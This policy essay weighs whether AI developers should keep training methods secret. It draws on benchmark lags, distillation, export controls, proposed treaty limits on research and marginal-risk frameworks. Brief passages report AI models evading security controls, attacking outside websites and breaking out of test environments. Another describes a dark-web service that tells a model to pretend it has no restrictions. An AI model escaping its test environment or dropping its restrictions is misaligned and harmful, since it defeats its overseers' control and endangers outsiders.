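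Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper on how it had trained the model. The training used problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not completely caught up. On Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 update of R1 scores about 142, nearly level with OpenAI's full o1, released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and that o1 took perhaps ten times as much, though the o1 figure is speculative. Several other companies also had reasoning models within months.

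Meta took 23 months to replicate a published method, while DeepSeek took about four to replicate the hidden one behind o1, so secrecy can't be the main cause of such delays. DeepSeek had less left to do than Meta had in 2020. About four fifths of the compute behind R1 had already gone into DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model it started from, and only one stage was missing. Many more companies were also looking for the method, and they knew from o1's scores that the search was worthwhile.

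Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI recounts that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information. They could do this partly because AlphaFold 2 needed far less compute than a frontier language model.

### How far behind followers are now

Outsiders can see when a rival's models reach a given benchmark score, but not when the rival learns a particular method. Most measurements compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones.

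Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 is the most carefully explained. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test, which is generous to open models, put them four months behind on average. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the average lag was six months.

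Governments have measured it too, mostly for hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks on computer networks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a model nearly seven months old on the long ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broader set of benchmarks. Newer results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

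| Measured by | Date | Capability | Lag of the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | broad set of benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
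| Raschka | December 2026 | earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's had widened slightly from the three months it averaged between 2023 and October 2025. Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as the developers do.

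As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all of these lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. The second measure is the one that matters for safety, and estimating it requires a forecast. The open models in Epoch AI's study were eight points behind, and Epoch AI puts the recent pace of the frontier at 14 points a year. At that pace, the open models would need about seven months to reach the frontier's present level, so the four-month figure probably understates how far behind they are.

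A sudden jump by the leader widens the gap. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large gains in hacking ability it saw in two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "significantly below" the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

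### What else sets the lag

A lag of four to eight months isn't necessarily a measure of how long secrecy delayed a method's spread. A follower may be behind for other reasons, and some of what it does to catch up doesn't require the method.

The most obvious reason followers lag is that they have less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. At that disadvantage, followers would lag even if every training method were public. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese access to the best chips has been restricted throughout that time.

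Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to nine months. It attributes this to tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and to American developers' improved defences against distillation. Neither changes what leading developers publish about training, so if the forecast is right, the lag will grow by at least half without any extra secrecy about training methods. One of the defences, hiding a model's chain of thought, does withhold some evidence of how the model works, though.

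Chips don't explain everything either. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon has plenty of chips. Skill also matters, as does how much a company wants to compete at the frontier and how willing it is to release the weights of its best model. Meta, for example, argued for open weights in 2024, but by early 2026 it was planning to withhold the weights of its next model, at least at first.

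The leading labs probably have an advantage in talent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Higher pay attracts people who can find new methods and makes them less likely to leave with existing ones.

Distillation shortens the lag. Epoch AI cites results from smaller open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The full R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 80% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, one with 7 billion solved 56%, and one with 1.5 billion solved only 29%. So distillation works well until the student is much smaller than the teacher. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and Anthropic's accusations imply that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion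 from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though not ten times less.

This makes good scores hard to interpret. After White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tests lent some support to the charge. If the charge is true, a model can score close to the frontier on general benchmarks while its developer's methods are much further behind.

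These lags also start too late, because they count from the day a closed model goes on sale and the developer knew the method earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 12 months before Claude 3 Opus overtook it, but its lead was about 18 months if GPT-4's six months of post-training are included. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and its index can't include a model that outsiders have never tested.

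MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, which is one sign that withholding knowledge holds followers back. Epoch AI infers that the two companies don't learn enough from the leaders to avoid having to find out for themselves what works. But they may also be looking for methods of their own, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Keeping a single method secret seems to delay a rival with enough compute and good engineers by a few months. Cottier's six months for GPT-3 and the four months from o1 to R1 are the best guides available, but they are rough, as Cottier's interval shows. Secrecy may add no delay for a developer without the compute. But a leader that keeps finding new methods, and keeps each one secret for five months, stays five months ahead on methods. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimated, that lead is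 equivalent to having about twice the compute.

### Whether AI agents speed up copying

AI agents, which are models that can write code, run it and act on the results, might shorten the delay. Rediscovering a method takes many experiments, and a rival that can automate them needs fewer experts and less time.

The direct measurements of how well AI agents can reproduce research are old. In 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in the field reached 41% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 27%. The models tested date from 2024. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has since risen from 143, o1's score, to 159 by April 2026, so today's agents would presumably do much better.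 But PaperBench gave agents the paper, which a developer withholding a method would not provide.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had worked backwards from security fixes to the Firefox web browser and produced working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. This partial disclosure was enough because a fix shows where the flaw was. A sentence in a press release about how a company trained its model might give a capable agent a similar start.

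However, an agent can test an attack on a browser within seconds, while testing a training method requires training a model. Alex Paino's remark about OpenAI's failed ideas implies that a small test may give the wrong result. Agents could therefore speed up the reading, guessing and coding involved in replication, but not the wait for chips. Cottier found that chips were the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, and they still account for most of the cost.

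The leader also has agents, and can run more of the best ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the resulting speed-up in research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected it to become important within a few years. It thought the speed-up could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the gap in compute stayed the same. That would extend the leader's advantage even though each secret would last less time. In the earlier example, if agents doubled the rate of rediscovery from 1.0 to 2.0 a year, the mean delay would fall from five months to three and a half, and the chance of a secret lasting a year would fall from 9% to 3%. To stay as far ahead as before, the leader would have to find new methods correspondingly faster.

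## Spread to less cautious developers and states

Holding a rival back for a few months reduces risk only if the rival would otherwise do something dangerous with the method. Each additional developer that can train a dangerous model is one more that might skip a precaution, so the danger can grow with the number of developers even if all are equally careful.

### Why the number of developers matters

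Suppose that a safeguard is costly, such as six months of testing before anyone uses a new model, and that each developer has a probability p of skipping it. If n developers decide independently, the chance that at least one of them skips it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10%, the chance is 27% for three developers and 65% for ten.

By the same formula, a fourth developer adds about 7 percentage points and an eleventh about 3.5. But if the fourth has a 50% chance of skipping the safeguard, it adds 36 points. The next developer's chance of skipping the safeguard can therefore affect the risk several times more than the number of existing developers does.

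Developers' decisions are correlated, because they hire one another's staff, watch one another's release dates, and in many cases answer to the same government. Suppose that half the time the industry is calm and each developer has only a 1% chance of skipping the safeguard, while the other half of the time a race raises the chance to 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten developers skips the safeguard falls from 65% to 49%, because the failures tend to happen together. For three developers, it falls only from 27% to 25%. Competition can also raise the risk, since newcomers may make everyone hurry. If having ten developers raised each one's chance from 10% to 15%, the chance of at least one failure would be 80%, assuming independent decisions.

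The formula also gives the chance of a skipped safeguard, not of a catastrophe. If one skipped safeguard in twenty led to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.5% with three developers and 4.9% with ten. That chance would still grow almost in proportion to the number of developers, but it would be much lower than the chance of a skipped safeguard.

Whether one in twenty is too high or too low depends on the model. In 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On that definition, one careless developer is plainly enough to cause a catastrophe, and the commentary argues that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Today's models do not meet that definition.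 According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic evaded security controls and attacked outside websites in the summer of 2026, and no catastrophe followed.

Other developers might also limit the damage, for example by using their own models to fix the flaws that a careless developer's model exploits. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up in general, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. So one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe with some technologies well before superintelligence, but probably not with all of them.

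### Who is near the frontier, and what holds them back

American companies lead in AI capabilities. Every model that has topped Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led another index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

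In a well-known comparison reported by The Next Web (2026), Stanford University found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The percentage means little because it divides a 39-point lead by a score of about 1,460 on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual interpretation of such scores, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This suggests that the two models are similarly pleasant to use, but it is weak evidence of how they compare on the difficult tasks that worry safety researchers.

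Among China's AI developers, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large, profitable companies, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) are start-ups that depend on investors. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited capital and US export controls on chips constrain the start-ups in particular. Talent seems to be less of a problem. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

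The same article puts America's total AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 several years earlier. Chinese-made chips can't yet fill the gap. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

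Chinese developers have therefore relied on American chips, often in other countries. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. On 19 November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for large overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses this access entirely.

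The rule will hurt some developers more than others. Consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips to fall back on. Europe has money and talent too, but scaling01 sees no meaningful interest there in competing for the frontier.

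### Where a published method would help most

On the earlier conversion from Epoch AI's figures, a method three times as efficient is worth about four months of progress at the frontier. That would recover a good part of the six months Moonshot expects to lose on each release, so an American developer that published such a method would undo some of the effect of the export controls. Moonshot would still be short of chips, though, and might not have enough to use a method that works only in very large runs.

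Publication would help developers more if they have plenty of chips. By Raschka's count, Amazon lags despite having them, so it presumably lacks methods or skill. The same may be true of Meta, and of Alibaba and ByteDance for as long as their chip stocks last. Published methods could remove the main obstacle for these companies. In that case, other American companies might benefit most from an American developer's openness, a possibility missing from the usual argument about reckless foreign rivals.

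A paper describing training methods would be of almost no use to a government with little compute and few experienced engineers. It could greatly help a state that already had a large stock of chips and wanted to start a secret project, because hiring people who know the methods would be expensive and might reveal the project.

Post-training recipes may have become unusually valuable to the Chinese start-ups, because a company that can no longer copy an American model's reasoning has more use for a paper explaining how to produce such reasoning. The Business Times' sources say that American developers' defences against distillation have slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source expected the new chip rule to delay it until early 2027 or later. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training,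 while the limits on overseas computing affect the big pretraining runs.

### How much is known about who is careful

The argument about numbers treats all developers alike. But the usual case for withholding assumes that the leading developer is more careful than those behind it, and there is little evidence for this.

Governments' stated positions give little indication of which country's developers are likely to take more time over safety. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for openness and sharing in AI, and in the same speech for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government knows the two goals can conflict and insists on both. Other Chinese bodies put more weight on control. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the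 planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that the standards body began drafting rules for open releases. The American government called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

The companies' behaviour is mixed as well. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their recent models, and that Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing its weights. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for similar reasons. But the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by AISI. American models had also escaped from their tests, and some then attacked outsiders.

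The Chinese companies' changes also followed government signals, including a proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The changes are good evidence that these companies respond to pressure from Beijing, but weaker evidence of what they would do without it. Removing hacking skills from a model also does not show that a company would delay a profitable model it could not control.

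Developers can easily revise the precautions they promise in published safety frameworks, as OpenAI's change of principles since its 2018 *Charter* illustrates. An independent rating that relies on such documents favors developers that write them, and can't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one that publishes little. AISI's and CAISI's tests of Chinese models are more objective, but they mostly measure what the models can do.

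Developers differ most clearly in what they release. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and the leading American developers mostly don't, although Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and Amazon has released some. This difference is a reasonable basis for ranking developers on the risk of misuse, but not on how careful they are in general, and least of all on the danger of losing control of an AI. The argument for withholding is therefore stronger if it relies on the number of developers rather than on the leader being more careful than the others.

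### When others publish anyway

One leader's secrecy achieves little if another developer publishes something just as good. After DeepSeek published its account of R1, OpenAI's silence about o1 protected much less than before. Chinese developers continue to release capable models every few months, and other countries build on them, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its release, turned out to be based on DeepSeek-V3.

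Gains also spread among Chinese developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one of them has distilled an American model, the others can freely distill from that developer's model. An American method can therefore lose some of its value as a secret even if only one company distills a model trained with it.

However, Chinese developers usually don't publish a full training recipe. According to ChinaTalk, they release their models' weights and architecture but withhold the training data, the process for preparing it and the training code. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data helped considerably more than better architecture and training settings, so the withheld part may be the more valuable one.

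Defenders of withholding can also reply that the published methods come from models behind the frontier, so they do not reveal the leader's latest discoveries. But a model may trail only because its developer has fewer chips, in which case its training methods may be as good as the leader's.

On the earlier conversion, sixteen times as much compute is worth about ten months of progress. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate of 13 months. Yet the Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, so something other than compute is making up the remaining three to seven months. The institute attributes this to distillation. Anthropic also cites talent and loopholes in the export controls, although it has an interest in stricter rules on both chips and distillation. Moonshot credits original changes to Kimi K3's architecture and denies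 that its gains came from distillation.

If distillation explains most of the difference, Chinese methods are probably worse than the leaders', and withholding still provides some protection. If better methods explain it, Chinese papers may already contain techniques as efficient as those that American companies keep secret. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot since American companies tightened their defences support the first explanation, at least in part. Chinese papers are also unlikely, for now, to reveal methods whose benefits appear only in runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, because such methods are hard to discover for a company that has never trained a model of that size.

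China may soon publish less. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the most powerful models, including weights, source code, architecture and techniques for more efficient training. The rule would cover any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk found that only four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold, and none had reached the compute threshold.

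According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, and other open-source technology may qualify for automatic approval. ChinaTalk therefore expects companies to rush releases before the rule is final. It is less clear whether publishing a technology for the first time would count as an export. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for releasing models openly. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal in early December.

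ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. The controls could still slow the spread of methods, and they would have the force of law, unlike an American company's own policy.

### Proposals to restrict publication by law

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI had become the first prominent AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings, for fear of helping somebody build an uncontrollable superintelligence. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) proposed that the whole field assess risks before publication, as biotechnology and computer security already did in some cases. The proposal would limit how researchers share dangerous findings, but not the research itself.

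The Technical Governance Team's draft treaty goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and would monitor those above 10^22. The argument for also restricting research is that better methods achieve more with the same compute. If methods improve threefold a year, then after five years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP does with today's methods. If they improve sixfold a year, this would take about three years. A limit on compute alone would therefore weaken unless the treaty's members kept lowering it, which would make it harder to enforce because smaller runs are harder to detect.

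Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, or help others do it. The commentary suggests that individual countries could begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

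The commentary offers several precedents:

- The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. People call this the "born secret" doctrine.
- American arms-export rules restricted cryptography until 1996.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions.
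- At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

According to the draft's commentary, such precedents show that a plan can be carried out, not that it will work. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere. The courts never settled whether the secrecy doctrine is constitutional. Secrecy failed because somebody else published, which is probably how it would fail for AI.

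Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, notes speculation that blanket restrictions like "born secret" may violate the US Constitution. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that courts could strike down limits on AI research and advises lawmakers to prepare for lawsuits. Partnership on AI also considers simply restricting publication undesirable because openness has so many benefits.

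Enforcement may be harder still. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports a finding that developers needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would monitor only clusters of more than 16 such chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every small cluster in the world. He lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors and review of papers before publication. He also points out that developers usually need much more compute to confirm that an idea works at scale, which makes them easier to detect. Inspectors would probably need to watch tens of thousands of people at most. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level, but he calls this speculative. AI systems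 may soon do much of the research, and they would be easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

MIRI's case for a treaty also gives only limited support to voluntary withholding, because the treaty would stop the dangerous research, while a company that withholds its methods continues it. Barnett and Scher compare a world of lightly regulated private companies with one in which the US government runs a single national project and limits the spread of AI. They rate the risk of misuse as high in the first and low in the second, but the risk of losing control as high in both. If they are right, keeping methods within a small group would mainly reduce misuse by others and do little to prevent loss of control, the danger MIRI fears most.

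Even MIRI does not always treat restrictions on research as essential. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another of the team's papers, considers stopping AI chip production because the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. If it does not, the world might be able to delay dangerous AI for decades without limits on algorithmic research, though such limits would help.

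## Malicious users compared with rival laboratories

Criminals and terrorists can read a published training method as easily as a rival laboratory can, but using it is much harder because it requires an expensive engineering project. If no criminal or terrorist group could carry out that project, publishing would help only laboratories and governments, and the case for withholding would depend on what they did with the method.

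### What a small group would need

Following a frontier developer's recipe is very expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier models, estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. Chips account for roughly half to two thirds of development costs, and research staff for another quarter to half.

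Weaker models are much cheaper. Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours to train, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost at about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that a usable model, well short of the frontier, would cost $8–14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips and $19–32 million on the older A100s.

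*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects figures on what attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin, which is eleven times the cost of Llama 2 but less than the cost of a frontier model in 2026. Zhang warns that data on expensive operations is sparse, so Aum may not be as exceptional as it looks.

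A criminal group would need skilled staff and time as well as money. Cottier estimates that about four experienced people could have replicated GPT-3, but even a team that small would be hard for a criminal group to recruit, because other employers pay such people very well. Zhang suggests that sustained research at the frontier takes an organisation of a hundred people or more. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, half of the plots took no more than about 95 days to plan, which is about as long as Epoch AI allows for a single training run.

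### Easier ways to get a dangerous model

Few criminals have reason to train a model, because they can use somebody else's. A subscription to a leading hosted model costs $20 to $100 a month. According to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models hosted by their developers. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), Biasini analysed prompts that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers, which were running ordinary products such as Claude Code and Gemini.

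CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model in the same way, so recorded cases are a biased sample, and open weights probably account for more misuse than the records suggest. Evidence already points that way for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are most commonly made with modified open-weight image models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

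Tools at the low end of the market are less capable. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a study of "hacker AI" services on the dark web. Researchers examined the leaked source code of one service and found an open-weight model from Mistral, with instructions to pretend that it had no restrictions. The service mostly retold public articles on cybersecurity. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid for it.

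| Route | Documented cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $20–100 a month | the developer's refusals and monitoring |
| Open-weight model, as released | free to download | hardware to run the largest models |
| Open-weight model with further training | $50,000 to $10 million | engineers who can alter a model's weights |
| New model from a published method, well short of the frontier | $8–32 million | chips, staff and time |
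| New frontier model from a published method | hundreds of millions of dollars | all of these, on a much larger scale |

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. At the roughly $40,000 Zhang gives for an H100, those would cost about $2.6 million, although a user could rent them. Smaller open models need far less hardware, and the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single chip. A group with $10 million could follow a published recipe to train something like Llama 2, or it could download a much better model without paying for training.

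### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues formalised this kind of comparison for open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which a model increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. Their framework asks an analyst to:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
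2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. give evidence of the additional risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. Such a study can correctly describe what a model can do and still leave the marginal risk unknown. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is also on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly increase people's access to such information compared with the internet alone. But Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices using several leading models were about four times as accurate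 on biosecurity questions as novices using web search. Answering questions is still very different from doing laboratory work.

The framework gives different results for different readers of the same paper on training methods. A terrorist group can already use hosted models and open-weight models several months behind them, so a recipe it cannot afford to follow adds almost nothing to its capabilities. A laboratory with plenty of chips already has its own methods, so the paper adds whatever improvement it offers over those.

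The weakness of marginal risk as a measure is its baseline. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek, did about as well, so by that comparison the release added little, although Zhang reports that OpenAI still concluded it might add some new capability. But those other models were part of the baseline only because their developers had released them. A long series of releases can therefore add a great deal of risk even if each one adds little to the one before.

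The baseline also changes after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, since users can train a model further and remove its protections. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws to be low, but only on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Epoch AI has since reported that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, which suggests that the judgement needs revisiting. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

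### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Publication can also help people protect themselves, which a comparison of attackers' abilities would miss. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide whether a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain more if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and can absorb and apply it. The same factors matter for defenders, as do how many more people will start looking for a defence, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

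Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. At the other extreme, publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help other countries defend against one. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was generally less favourable to defenders than software flaws were, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

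A training method is harder to classify than any of these. It helps readers build a general-purpose model, which can be used for attack or defense, and it does not reveal a particular weakness that somebody could repair. The effect of publishing it therefore depends mostly on which readers can use it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the readers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it for themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is disclosed. A scientific insight is most useful to highly capable organisations that came close to discovering it. Code helps less capable ones, since the most capable could reconstruct it from the paper. Model weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

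For a frontier training method, criminals and terrorists are below the zone of those who benefit from publication. The leading laboratories may be above it, since they might soon find the method themselves. The zone includes well-funded followers, such as the Chinese start-ups when they can rent enough chips, and perhaps Amazon and Meta. If the method is very hard to discover, the zone also includes other leading laboratories.

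Withholding a training method only matters against groups with enough compute to use it. OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that the delay was futile. GPT-2 was small enough for students to train, so knowing the method was nearly as good as having the weights. Frontier models now take far more compute to train, which protects the public from small groups more than any publication policy does.

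Shevlane and Dafoe's framework conflicts in one respect with judging publication by its marginal risk. Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them disregard this and ask what policy they would want the whole field to adopt. This advice makes sense if every laboratory is likely to reason the same way, because each could then excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is less convincing when the other publisher is a Chinese company that an American laboratory's example will not influence.

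### Commey's model, with methods in place of weights

Commey puts numbers on a similar argument for weights. His model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can find a substitute for a withheld model. Opportunists use whatever is easily available. Defenders include the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, then releasing the weights increases its expected capability after t years by

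gain = q × e^(−λt)

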